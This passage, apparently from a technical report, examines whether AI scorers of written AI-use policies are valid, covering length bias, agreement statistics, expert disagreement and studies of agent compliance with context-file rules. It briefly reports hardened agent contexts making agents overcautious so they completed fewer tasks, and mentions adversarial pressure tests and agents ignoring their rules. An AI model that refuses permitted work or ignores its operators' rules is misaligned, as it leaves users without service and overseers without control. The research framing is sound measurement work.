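Yang and colleagues tested the effect of padding by adding a fixed, innocuous string to answers in the LLMBar pairs. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax releases. Norman and colleagues also studied one of those releases, MiniMax M2.7, and found a correlation with length of 0.0004. The two measures use different scales and questions, but they suggest that a model can show no preference for length among ordinary answers and still respond to padding.

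Research on machine translation shows that the effect of length on scores depends on what the extra words contain. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied automatic scorers that rate a translation without a reference version. In one experiment, they took a short error-free translation and extended it to five passages by adding error-free translations of the next passages in the same document. All six scorers gave the five-passage versions lower scores than the short originals in every language pair. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop was between 1.8 and 8.6 points on a 100-point scale.

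The other experiment compared shorter and longer translations of the same text. Two professional bilingual annotators confirmed that the translations in each of 1,759 pairs were equal in quality. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, showed almost no preference for either length. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the longer version. Counting a tie as half a win, the shorter version won 40.6% of the time for translations from English and 42.2% for translations into English.

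Four of the six scorers in the first experiment were language models that looked for errors and deducted points for each one. Every extra passage added another chance of a false alarm. A policy scorer that starts from full marks and deducts points for each ambiguity could similarly penalise a forty-page policy for its length. A scorer that awards points for each topic it finds is more likely to favour the long policy.

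### Three hundred words of mission statement

A company can test its own scorer by adding two texts, separately, to the refund rule. One is 300 words of mission statement about the company's history, its values and its commitment to service. The other is a 20-word exception:

"If no supervisor is on duty, the assistant may approve refunds up to $300 but must hold any larger refund."

The mission statement makes the 34-word rule almost ten times as long but doesn't help decide any cases. The exception tells the assistant what to do where it would otherwise have to guess. If the dimensions are defined as before, the scores should change as shown below, where the last row is for a deletion.

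| Edit | Words | Clarity | Completeness | Coverage | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the mission statement | +300 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Add the exception | +20 | Same | Up | Same | Same |
| Delete the duty to hand over to a person | −13 | Up | Down | Down | Same |

Coverage stays the same when the company adds the exception because the policy already dealt with refunds. Deleting the duty to hand over removes the ambiguous phrase "safety problem", so the remaining text is clearer, but the policy no longer covers safety reports. If all four scores fell after this deletion, the scorer would probably be responding to length or to a general impression.

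The company should check the mission statement before using it as padding, because it may change what the policy tells a chatbot to do. "We always put the customer first", for example, might lead a chatbot to grant a doubtful refund. If the list of required topics includes a statement of purpose, adding the mission statement should also raise the coverage score, but two sentences of purpose should raise it as much as 300 words.

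Suppose that, averaged over several runs, adding the mission statement raises the completeness score by 0.5 and adding the exception raises it by 0.2. The scorer may have detected the exception, but the mission statement raised the score more even though it settles nothing. The cause could be its length or its earnest tone. Adding 300 words in a neutral tone, such as a list of office addresses, would help distinguish the two. The company should also test both additions on many other policies, because a 34-word rule is unusually short and the same padding might not change the score of a twenty-page document.

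Deleting text from a real document is quicker than writing padding, but the results are harder to interpret if the deleted text was useful. Gao and colleagues removed the reference lists from papers before DeepSeek-V3 reviewed them. The model then picked the better of two papers 66% of the time, compared with 57% with the references included, and they suggest that the shorter input may have reduced length bias. However, the average error in its soundness ratings, measured against human ratings on a four-point scale, rose from 0.47 to 0.53. A reference list is part of the evidence for a paper's soundness, so removing it changed more than length. The samples were also small, with 96 comparisons and 32 soundness ratings.

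### Adjusting for length

A company that sees its scores rise with length might regress score on word count and keep only the part of each score that length does not predict. This removes credit for real coverage along with any length bias.

To see how much it can remove, imagine a perfect completeness scorer that ignores padding. Each policy's length consists of content, meaning words that settle cases, and padding. The two vary independently, with a variance of 4 for content and 1 for padding:

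score = content

length = content + padding

These scores correlate with length at 0.89 although the scorer has no bias. The slope of the regression is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, so the adjusted score is

content − 0.8 × (content + padding) = 0.2 × content − 0.8 × padding

Content contributes 0.2² × 4 = 0.16 to the variance of the adjusted scores, and padding contributes 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. The original scores measured completeness perfectly, but 80% of the variance in the adjusted scores comes from padding, with less padding scoring higher. A two-line policy with no padding could outrank a thorough policy with an average amount of it.

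Controlling for length when choosing test cases can also introduce the opposite bias. RewardBench, a benchmark for automatic scorers, contains pairs of answers in which one is correct. To prevent scorers from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, its designers required the correct one to be no longer than the other. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of the pairs, so scorers could do better than chance by choosing the shorter one.

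It is better to control for content. People can count how many situations on an agreed list each policy settles, and the company can then fit

score = b₀ + b₁ × situations settled + b₂ × words + error

Here b₂ estimates how much extra words raise the score among policies that settle the same number of situations. For the perfect scorer, b₂ would be zero if the count were exact. When people miss some content, b₂ can be positive because word count partly stands in for what they missed. If the count in the invented example has a reliability of 0.80, the regression gives count and length equal weights of 0.44 in the example's units, even though the scorer still ignores padding. A positive b₂ is therefore a reason to run the padding test, not proof of bias. The padding test does not depend on anyone's count.

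Experts may also favor longer policies. Chen and colleagues found that their predictor, which used only surface features, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets when given both texts in a pair. A company that compares its scorer with experts should first check how well word count alone predicts the experts' ratings. If word count predicts them almost as well as the scorer does, the scorer's agreement with the experts is weak evidence that it measures anything more than length.

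### Passages missed in long documents

Length can also change a score because the scorer overlooks part of the text. Domhan and Zhu (2025), whose work Zhang and colleagues cite, found that language models evaluating translations identified fewer errors and ranked translation systems less accurately when the input was longer.

If the same happens with policies, its effect depends on the rubric's criteria. Suppose a forty-page policy requires approval for refunds above $200 on page 6 and above $250 in an appendix. A scorer that misses the contradiction will mark the policy too high for clarity. If it also misses a paragraph about shifts without a supervisor, it will mark the policy too low for completeness. These errors may partly cancel in an overall score, which would look reasonable even though the scorer had missed both passages.

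To test whether a scorer misses more contradictions in longer policies, a company can plant the same contradiction in two-, ten- and forty-page versions of a policy and count how often the scorer reports it. The longer versions should contain ordinary rules from the company's other policies, because a contradiction may be easier to find among obvious filler. The company also needs versions without the contradiction to count false alarms, since a scorer that reports contradictions everywhere would pass the test.

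Long inputs can also cause scoring to fail. Zhang and colleagues compared shorter and longer translations in 1,759 pairs. The software could read the results for both translations in only 731 pairs when Llama 3.1 8B did the scoring, and in 940 when Qwen3 8B did. Failures became more common as the translations got longer, even though the researchers had limited the texts to about 500 tokens, roughly a page. Larger models may fail less often, but a company that discards failed runs should check whether they come mostly from its longest policies.

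Scoring a policy section by section keeps each input short, but a scorer given page 6 and the appendix separately cannot detect that their refund limits differ. The company would also need a check that collects every limit, deadline and named role from the whole document and compares them.

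## Do the scores agree with expert reviewers?

An organisation that doubts its scorer will probably ask an expert to rate the same policies, then compare the two sets of scores. Few researchers have done this for written AI policies. CSET compared models with human reviewers on only six documents, and Japan's AI Safety Institute produced a more detailed comparison. Most of the evidence concerns urban plans, security policies and clinical guidelines. The results range from poor to near-perfect agreement, partly because researchers measured agreement in different ways.

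### Three experts and five models

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with each of nine other public documents on AI safety, including South Korea's AI framework act, a Southeast Asian guide to AI governance and two White House documents. ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the activities that each document describes, such as hiring technical experts, and sorted them into 15 categories, such as data quality, transparency and international cooperation. For each category, five other models then summarised the two documents in each pair, described their differences and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

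These scores measure similarity, not quality, so a pair of equally vague documents could get a 5. The study is still relevant to quality scores because in both tasks a model considers policy text under a named heading and gives it a whole-number score.

Three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs, one matching the British agenda with the 2023 US executive order on AI and the other matching it with the 2025 *America's AI Action Plan*. On average, a model's scores differed from an expert's by between 1 and 2 points.

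In their published scores, the experts differed from one another by an average of 0.6 points on the first pair of documents and 1.0 on the second. A program that gave every category a 2 would have differed from the experts by 1.1 points on average, near the low end of the models' average differences. The size of the gap between the models and the experts therefore gives no evidence that the models could tell similar passages from dissimilar ones. It doesn't show that they couldn't, either, because a model could rank the categories correctly and still score them all too high.

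The experts' check was also not independent, because they worked from the extracted activities and from model-written summaries and comparisons. If ChatGPT-5.2 had missed a passage about incident reporting, neither the models' scores nor the experts' would have reflected it. Using the same material should, if anything, have brought the scores closer together, so experts who read the full documents might have disagreed with the models even more.

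Semitsu and colleagues suggest that their prompts contributed to the gap, because they described each of the six levels in a few words and gave no detailed rubric or scored examples. They recommend using the system to draft summaries and point out possible differences for people to review.

### What "agreement" can mean

Suppose experts give four policies 1, 2, 3 and 4 for clarity. Scorer A gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, while scorer B gives all four a 3. Both scorers are one point away from the experts on average, but scorer A puts the policies in the same order as the experts and scorer B doesn't distinguish between them.

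Correlation distinguishes the two scorers. Scorer A's scores have a correlation of 1 with the experts' scores, while scorer B's have none because they never vary. But correlation doesn't reflect scorer A's constant offset of one point, just as it didn't reflect how harshly the models marked the Brazilian essays.

A Bland–Altman analysis, common in medicine, reports the offset and the scatter separately. The investigator subtracts the expert's score from the scorer's for each document and calculates

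limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

About 95% of the differences should fall between the limits of agreement. For scorer A, both limits are +1, so subtracting a point from every score would correct it completely. Scorer B has a smaller mean difference, 0.5, but its limits run from −2.0 to 3.0, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not fully correct it.

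The absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) combines both kinds of error in one number. It equals 1 only when the scores are identical, and either an offset or scatter lowers it.

For yes-or-no items, researchers often report the percentage of identical answers. Suppose an expert and a model each check a policy for 100 required items, with these results:

| | Model: present | Model: absent | Total |
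|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: present | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Expert: absent | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The model agrees with the expert on 80 items, but so would a program that answered "present" every time.

Kappa corrects for this. The expert answers "present" for 80% of the items and the model for 90%, so if their answers were unrelated, they would still agree on

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

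of the items. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23

The program that always answers "present" would have a kappa of 0.

A drafting team that uses the model to find missing content would care most about the bottom row. The model finds only 5 of the 20 gaps the expert found. It reports 10 gaps in total, so half of them are false alarms.

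Kappa also depends on how common gaps are. If the expert and the model agreed on 40 present items and 40 absent ones, with 10 disagreements in each direction, they would still agree on 80% of the items, but kappa would be 0.60. Some researchers prefer AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided answers. It estimates chance agreement from the average share of "present" answers, which is 85% in the table. Chance agreement is then 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.255, and AC1 is 0.73. A vendor could therefore correctly report 80% agreement, an AC1 of 0.73 or a kappa of 0.23 from the same answers. The four counts in the table are more informative than any of these figures.

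### Plans and security policies

Fu, Wang and Li's *Can ChatGPT Evaluate Plans?* (2024) was an early test, using ten climate change plans rather than AI policies. On average, ChatGPT's results matched those of human coders 68% of the time. ChatGPT had trouble with planners' jargon but picked up details that could help people correct their own errors. Readers can't tell whether 68% is much better than chance without knowing how often the coders gave each answer. Models have also improved a great deal since then. *Automating Plan Evaluation Using Agentic Large Language Models* (2025) compares human evaluations with those from newer systems, in which several model agents share the work or software first retrieves the relevant passages. It gives the limited reliability of manual evaluation as one reason to automate.

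In the preprint *Assessing the Validity and Utility of LLM-Supported Qualitative Analysis* (Ghasri, Liddle and colleagues, 2026), Grok, ChatGPT and Claude answered 41 questions about each of five plans from regional bodies of England's National Health Service. Two researchers had answered the same questions independently and settled their differences, which took about six hours per plan. With the same prompts, accuracy was 83.4% for Grok, 54.5% for ChatGPT and 37.1% for Claude.

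"Accuracy" here included partial agreement, as well as disagreements in which the model had the better answer or was the only one to find relevant evidence. Grok may therefore have fully agreed with the researchers on far fewer than 83.4% of the questions, and the figure can't be compared with the 68% for climate plans. The definition is still reasonable for judging whether a model is useful, because people miss things too, and when the researchers checked the evidence that only a model had found, none of it was invented.

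Security policies are the documents most like an organisation's AI-use policy. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) used a language model to check the policies of two organisations against 1,007 controls, or security requirements, from a standard American catalogue. Each organisation had about 80,000 words of policy spread over dozens of documents. For each control, the model decided whether the policies covered it fully, partly or not at all. For example, a policy covers a control only partly if it requires regular reviews of who has access to a system but doesn't name a reviewer or a frequency.

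Two security researchers labelled every control independently, then agreed on final labels. The kappa between their independent labels was 0.76 for the first organisation and 0.71 for the second. Of the eight models, all now several generations old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the final labels most often, on 90.7% of the controls for the first organisation and 84.9% for the second. A program that always answered "not covered" would have been right 47% of the time for the first organisation and 44% for the second. Two of the small models that ran on local computers did worse than this program for the first organisation.

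The procedure mattered as much as the model. In the successful version, software first searched for the passages most relevant to a control. The model then judged the coverage and, in a separate step, listed what was missing. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the policy collection without this search, its accuracy fell to 54.6% and 51.8%. A company that pastes a long policy into a prompt and asks for a coverage score is using a procedure closer to the weaker version.

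The best model's agreement with the final labels cannot be compared directly with the experts' agreement with each other, because the experts' own answers helped to determine those labels. For the first organisation, the model matched the final labels on 90.7% of the controls. The experts' kappa of 0.76 corresponds to identical answers on about 86%, given the final shares of the three labels. If the discussion settled half of the disagreements in favour of each expert, each would have matched the final labels on about 93% of the controls for the first organisation and 91% for the second. On this rough estimate, the model was slightly less accurate than an individual expert for the first organisation and clearly less accurate for the second.

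Most of the stronger models' errors confused full coverage with partial coverage, or partial coverage with none. The two experts also disagreed mostly about whether coverage was full or partial. Saha and Shukla warn that labelling partial coverage as full gives false assurance, because nobody then looks for the missing part. Overall accuracy can hide these errors. Only 110 of the first organisation's controls had full coverage. If a model labelled those correctly but also marked 50 partly covered controls as fully covered, its accuracy would fall by only five percentage points, but nearly a third of its "fully covered" labels would be wrong.

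Expert reviewers also rated the model's explanations on a five-point scale. In the two organisations, the gaps it identified averaged 4.3 and 4.1 for correctness, and its recommendations averaged 3.7 and 3.5 for usefulness. For a team that uses a scorer only to prompt discussion, these ratings may matter more than accuracy. They may be somewhat too high, however, because it is easier to accept a gap the model has already pointed out than to find it in 350 pages of policy.

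### Clinical guidelines

For decades, researchers have rated the quality of clinical guidelines, which give doctors recommendations for treating a condition. The usual instrument, AGREE II, has 23 items in six domains. Appraisers score each item from 1 to 7, and domain totals are converted to percentages. One domain is clarity of presentation. Another is applicability, which concerns putting the guideline into practice and resembles actionability.

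Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool*, had GPT-4o score each of 28 drug-monitoring guidelines four times and compared the results with published human scores. The overall ICC was 0.753, which they call substantial. GPT-4o's scores averaged 12.5 percentage points higher than the human appraisers' scores.

For clarity, the mean difference was only −0.2 points, and Wang and colleagues describe clarity as the model's best domain. But the limits of agreement ran from −35.2 to 35.0. If people gave a guideline 60% for clarity, GPT-4o might have given it anything from about 25% to 95%. The model was too generous to some guidelines and too harsh to others, so the errors cancelled out in the average. A company that looked only at the mean difference would think its clarity scores were accurate, even though any one score could be far off.

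The high overall ICC is compatible with such wide limits. Wang and colleagues also calculated an ICC for each guideline, and only four were below 0.4. An ICC for a single guideline can reflect only differences between its items or domains. Guidelines tend to do much better on clarity than on applicability, so a model could get a good ICC by reproducing that pattern without identifying which guidelines are unusually clear. To find out whether a scorer can compare policies for clarity, the company would have to calculate agreement on clarity alone across policies.

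The offset also varies between studies. In *From Manual to Machine* (2025), GPT-4o and human appraisers used AGREE II to score 54 guidelines and consensus documents about day surgery. According to the scoping review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, GPT-4o's scores were 22 to 60 percentage points above the human scores, depending on the domain. The same model and instrument had an average offset of 12.5 points in one study and at least 22 points in every domain of the other. The documents, prompts and appraisers all differed, so the cause isn't clear, but a company could not have used a correction from one study in the other.

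The scoping review adds that models tended to credit guidelines with meeting requirements when the text lacked the details. This was especially common for stakeholder involvement, where GPT-4o's scores in the drug-monitoring study averaged 22.3 points above the human ones. Good guidelines usually involve patients and other affected groups, and a model may score a guideline as if it did too. A model would make the same error on the refund rule if it gave the rule credit for naming a backup approver because most approval rules name one. Such errors would produce the pattern in the invented table of 100 items, where overall agreement was high but few of the gaps were found.

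### Marking against a list of points

Agreement can be much closer when the model is told exactly what to look for. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built a set of questions about Chinese and American public policy and used language models to grade the open-ended answers from 0 to 5. When senior doctoral students in public policy graded a sample with the same rubric, their grades correlated with the models' at 0.87. The two sets of grades differed by 0.42 points on average, compared with 1 to 2 points on the Japanese institute's scale of the same length.

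The two grades were within one point of each other in 94% of cases, but a program that always answered 2 would have been within one point of the Japanese study's experts 69% of the time. The correlation is stronger evidence of agreement, because a program that always gives the same grade would show no correlation with the experts' grades.

Bao and colleagues had models grade answers about policies rather than the policies themselves. Each question came with a reference answer, and the grading prompt told the model to check for specific key points and give partial credit for those it found. The researchers attribute most of the close agreement to this method. Nobody has a reference answer for how clear a forty-page AI-use policy should be, so the result shows that models can match points against a list but doesn't establish that they can judge clarity.

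van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, examined a checklist of 21 yes-or-no items for statistical studies that group people by how they change over time. Five models applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that experts had already assessed. Breaking a dimension into well-written items makes policy scoring more like this task.

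Agreement varied widely between items. On one item, the models matched the experts only about 10% of the time, while coin tosses would have matched them about half the time. This suggests that the models consistently interpreted the item, or the evidence for it, differently from the experts.

Conditional and ambiguous items caused the most disagreement. After consulting eight experts, van der Kuil and colleagues replaced vague terms with observable criteria, split items that asked two things at once, and removed "if so" follow-up questions. They also limited the items to information that authors could reasonably be expected to report. Agreement rose with the revised items, even after correction for chance. When the checklist kept only items with high agreement, the models' total scores often ranked the studies in much the same order as the experts' scores did.

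The same changes would improve many policy items. For example, "Does the policy define a safety problem and, if so, say who must handle it?" combines two questions, and people may disagree about the right answer when the policy names a handler but doesn't define the problem. Splitting it into two items would avoid this.

Keeping only the items on which models and experts agree can leave out the most important ones. "Does the policy name the person who approves refunds?" is easy to answer with a quotation. "Would two support agents treat the same complaint as a safety problem?" is much harder, but it is closer to what clarity means for a rule. Models and experts could agree very closely on a checklist of easy items that mainly measures whether the policy contains certain names and headings. Messick calls this problem construct underrepresentation, and an agreement statistic would not reveal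 it.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors in Evaluating STROBE* (2026) shows that agreement can depend on the type of item. In 17 rheumatology articles, the models agreed completely with all the human reviewers on standard formatting elements (AC1 = 1.000). They agreed less on complex methodological items, according to the paper probably because they relied on surface-level information. Average agreement over the whole checklist would rise with the number of formatting items.

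### When experts disagree with each other

Expert ratings may be too inconsistent to serve as a standard. Even if a scorer measured clarity perfectly, its correlation with an expert's ratings could not be expected to exceed the square root of those ratings' reliability:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the expert ratings)

If one reviewer's clarity ratings have a reliability of 0.50, a perfect scorer would correlate with them at only about 0.71. A company that saw this figure might reject the scorer even though the reviewer's unreliable ratings had lowered the correlation.

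Averaging several reviewers' scores raises the limit on how closely a model can agree with them, but clarity may need more reviewers than other qualities do. *Evaluation of the quality of clinical guidelines for prophylaxis of venous thromboembolism* reports how the ICC for each domain of the AGREE instrument rose with the number of appraisers. No domain reached 0.75 with one or two appraisers. With three, applicability and one other domain reached it, but clarity stayed below 0.75 even with four. Many organisations would have only one lawyer or compliance officer check a scorer's output.

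*Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on expert disagreement. Four appraisers used AGREE II to score rehabilitation guidelines, a set that eventually reached 227. Although they had trained with the official manual, done a pilot assessment and discussed it with specialists in appraisal methods, their ICCs for the six domains ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 in the first formal round. The negative value was for clarity, where the appraisers agreed slightly less than chance would predict.

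After a consensus meeting, the ICCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. Mao and colleagues then wrote a workbook that described high, low and very low performance on each item, with examples. When the appraisers scored the guidelines again with the workbook, the ICCs rose to between 0.84 and 0.93. Part of the rise probably came from having already discussed and scored the guidelines more than once. But the ICCs were still between 0.84 and 0.92 in the final round, after new searches had added guidelines to the set, so the workbook seems to have had a lasting effect.

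The workbook also helped language models, but less. It raised the ICC between the model and the experts from 0.613 to 0.709 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.629 to 0.687 for o1-mini. The ICC between the two experts in this part of the study was 0.752. Mao and colleagues used a modified ICC with its own penalties for disagreement, so their values aren't directly comparable with those of other studies.

Before the workbook existed, comparing a model's clarity scores with one appraiser's would have told us almost nothing about the model. The later results are more informative, but they mainly show how well people and models apply the workbook's definition of clarity, not whether that definition is right.

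Separate teams may also use the same instrument differently. In *More than one third of clinical practice guidelines on low back pain*, Gianola, Bargeri and colleagues looked for guidelines that more than one team had appraised with AGREE II. They point out that when such appraisals differ, doctors and policymakers will struggle to tell how good the guideline is. The same scores from a scorer could then match one team's ratings but not another's.

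How a company should handle such disagreement depends on the cause. Suppose one reviewer gives the refund rule 5 for clarity and another gives it 2. The first may have overlooked the undefined "safety problem", and pointing it out would resolve the disagreement. Or the first may be rating how easy the rule is to read, and the second how consistently it would be applied. The company then needs to choose which of these to measure, because an average of 3.5 would describe neither.

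Some disagreements are about what a good policy should be like. One reviewer may want "safety problem" left open so that the assistant hands over when in doubt, just as some of the lawyers in the PolicyPad study rejected a heuristic that the therapists found useful. Adding reviewers or lengthening the rubric won't remove these disagreements. The company has to decide who sets the standard and record the views it overrules.

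Reviewers can also be wrong when they all agree. Models found evidence in the health plans that researchers had missed, so the company should have someone recheck the items on which its scorer and its experts differ. That person should see the quotations from both sides without knowing which came from the model. They should also recheck some of the items on which the scorer and the experts agree, because errors that both make would otherwise remain in the standard.

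To check the clarity scores, the company can ask experts to apply the policy instead of rating it, which relies less on their opinions. Suppose ten support managers each use the refund rule to decide what the assistant should do in twenty cases. They might all agree about the $250 refund but split six to four over the customer who reports a stolen password. Their disagreement would directly measure the rule's ambiguity, so a valid clarity score should be lower for rules that divide readers more often.

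## Do higher-scored policies produce better behaviour in AI systems?

An AI system can replace the support managers in that last test. If the system behaves better under higher-scored policies, the scores have predictive validity.

A direct study would need many policies, because each one gives only one pair of numbers, its score and a measure of behaviour under it. Researchers might score forty versions of a refund policy, run the same assistant under each version with the same requests, and check whether the higher-scored versions led to fewer wrong refunds. They would have to decide the correct action for each request in advance and judge all forty versions against those answers. Otherwise a policy that only told the assistant to be polite could do well because it requires so little.

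Nobody seems to have published a study like this. The nearest one tested only three versions of each agent's instructions.

### Three contexts, scored and tested

An agent's context is everything the model reads before it acts, including instructions, tool descriptions and reference material. In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) scored contexts with software from ProofAgent.ai, where he works. The software uses several language models to rate each context from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, such as role clarity, instruction consistency and guardrail coverage (whether the context says what to refuse, restrict or pass to a person).

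The study used three agents, for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting, running on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three versions of its context: a poor one, a structured one with clearer roles, tools and facts, and a "hardened" one that added explicit refusals, confirmations and escalation rules. The software ran each agent through 100 conversations of 25 turns designed to provoke mistakes, and language models scored the behaviour.

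| Context | Context score | Guardrail coverage | Safety of behaviour | Overall behaviour | Critical failures per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Structured | 8.1 | 7.0 | 4.95 | 5.49 | 1.33 |
| Hardened | 8.7 | 8.7 | 4.80 | 5.16 | 1.56 |

Behaviour improved a lot from the poor to the structured context, in line with the scores. From the structured to the hardened context, the score rose again, but behaviour got slightly worse. Even safety fell, although guardrail coverage, one of the two criteria meant to predict it, rose by 1.7 points. Bousetouane suggests that the extra rules made the agents more cautious, so they completed fewer tasks, but this doesn't easily explain the drop in safety. Bousetouane reports the averages without margins of error, so the drops may also be due to chance.

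Across the 300 conversations, the criteria correlated at between 0.40 and 0.63 with the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The poor context probably accounts for most of this correlation. For the three averages in the table, the correlation between context score and overall behaviour is 0.97, even though the highest-scored context did not produce the best behaviour. The study found no benefit from a higher score at the top of the scale, which is the range that matters to a company choosing between two decent drafts.

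There were also only nine contexts, three for each agent. If each context counts as one case, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.90. More conversations under the same nine contexts would narrow this interval very little.

The scores distinguished between kinds of change. Hardening raised guardrail coverage and protection against malicious instructions by 1.7 points each and instruction consistency by 1.3, while the other four criteria moved by 0.3 or less. But Bousetouane reports correlations only for the criteria and behaviours he expected to match. Since the poor contexts were worse on every criterion, role clarity might predict resistance to manipulation just as well as guardrail coverage does.

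Bousetouane calculated the behaviour scores without using the context score. However, the same software produced both, and its models may have biases that affect both. The better contexts were also longer (392, 732 and 1,010 tokens) and contained more facts and tool descriptions. The improvement is therefore evidence that agents do better with more useful information, but only weak evidence that better-written rules help.

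### One rule in four wordings

A cleaner experiment keeps the information the same and changes the wording. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the end of coding agents' context files, often called AGENTS.md. The rule required the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it added or modified. A program can check whether the agent complied without judgement.

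They wrote the rule in four styles:

- Prescriptive: a direct instruction to add the comment.
- Explanatory: the same instruction, with the reason that an audit system uses the comment to find functions an agent has touched.
- Conditional: "If you add or modify a Python function", followed by the instruction.
- Prohibitive: an order never to add or modify a function without the comment.

The agents worked on 86 programming tasks from 10 software projects that already had a context file. Tsuchida and colleagues tested four combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it, and repeated each task three times with each wording. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent had added or modified carried the comment. These are the percentages of compliant sessions:

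| Agent software and model | Prescriptive | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Wording made a significant difference in every combination except the last, where the agent hardly ever followed the rule. In the other three, the conditional version did worse than both the prescriptive and explanatory versions. But the best version varied. Adding a reason made almost no difference for Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 percentage points for Sonnet 5, and tripled it for gpt-oss-120b.

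All four wordings impose the same obligation, and careful readers would apply them to the same functions, so an accurate scorer would give them the same mark for clarity. If actionability means only that the reader can carry out the rule as written, the four wordings should also score the same on it, because any coding agent can add a comment. But a company that buys an actionability score may expect it to predict whether its agent will follow the rule.

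The results imply that no single score for a text can predict which wording will produce better behaviour in every system. A score that ranked the prescriptive version above the explanatory one would be right for Sonnet 5 but wrong for gpt-oss-120b, and the opposite ranking would be wrong for Sonnet 5. This is an inference, because Tsuchida and colleagues did not have anyone score the wordings.

In a rough breakdown of the sixteen percentages, differences between the four combinations account for 87% of the variation and differences between the wordings for 6%. The other 7% reflects chance and wordings that suited some combinations better than others. A score that depends only on the text could therefore explain at most 6% of the variation. For the two Claude models alone, wording accounts for 34%, so an actionability score might still be useful to a company that runs a few similar models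 and has checked the score on them.

Tsuchida and colleagues list four limits of their study. They wrote only one sentence in each style, so a difference between styles may come from the particular sentence. They tested only one rule, about a marker comment, and judged compliance strictly. They left out sessions in which the agent changed no function, which raises the percentages. The 86 tasks come from only 10 projects, so the significance tests may overstate the evidence.

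They advise developers to avoid conditional phrasing, suggesting that an agent is more likely to overlook a rule if it must first decide whether the rule applies. That advice suits rules whose conditions add nothing. The comment rule is one, because an agent that changes no functions has nowhere to put a comment. But the refund rule needs its conditions, because without the $200 limit the assistant would have to seek approval for every refund.

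### Longer files and contradictory rules

In an earlier study, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used almost the same marker comment and found no effect from several features that a policy scorer might reward or penalise. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, varying the length of the context file, the position of the rule in it, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule.

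McMillan detected no effect from file length, position, the number of files or the contradiction. The agent added the comment to 60.0% of functions when the file had 25 lines and to 64.0% when it had 500. It added the comment to 64.1% of functions with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. A further analysis favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and the number of files, McMillan could rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

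These results are compatible with those of Tsuchida and colleagues, because McMillan did not vary the wording. The compliance rates aren't comparable, since McMillan counted functions and Tsuchida and colleagues counted whole sessions. An agent with an independent 95% chance of marking each function would mark all 16 functions in a session only 44% of the time.

McMillan measured how often an agent followed a rule to put a particular comment inside each function. The agent followed it just as often when a second file told it not to put such comments there. This is the most awkward result for anyone who expects clarity scores to predict compliance, because expert reviewers would surely mark down a policy with two incompatible rules. But every function had to break one of the two rules. A lower clarity score would therefore have correctly reflected the contradiction, which a test of only one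 rule could not show.

The task affected compliance more than anything McMillan changed in the files. The agent complied in 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics page, but in only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. On average, the odds of compliance also fell by 5.6% with each further function in a session, although the decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and says it needs independent replication. It suggests that an assistant may follow a policy's rule in a short test but stop following it later in a long conversation.

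McMillan also ran sessions without any context file. The agents never added the comment in 1,669 functions, so the compliance in the other sessions must have come from the rule. Few policy rules would give such a clear result, because a support assistant might ask for approval before a large refund, or escalate a report of a burning battery, without being told to.

### From a policy to a set of tests

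Most rules are harder to check than a marker comment. *BMMS* (Behavioral Misalignment Metric Suite; Rhodes and Singer, 2026) describes a procedure for testing a model against any published policy.

1. Software extracts the policy's obligations, each with the passage it comes from.
2. Three language models decide whether each obligation is testable, meaning that an AI assistant could comply with it or break it in a single reply or action.
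3. The software writes four test requests for each obligation that passes: a direct request, one set in a scenario, a borderline case and one that pressures the model to break the rule.
4. Another language model judges each reply as compliant (0), marginal (0.5) or a violation (1), and leaves out replies that did not engage with the test.

The compliance score is then

compliance = 1 − (sum of weight × average violation) / (sum of weights)

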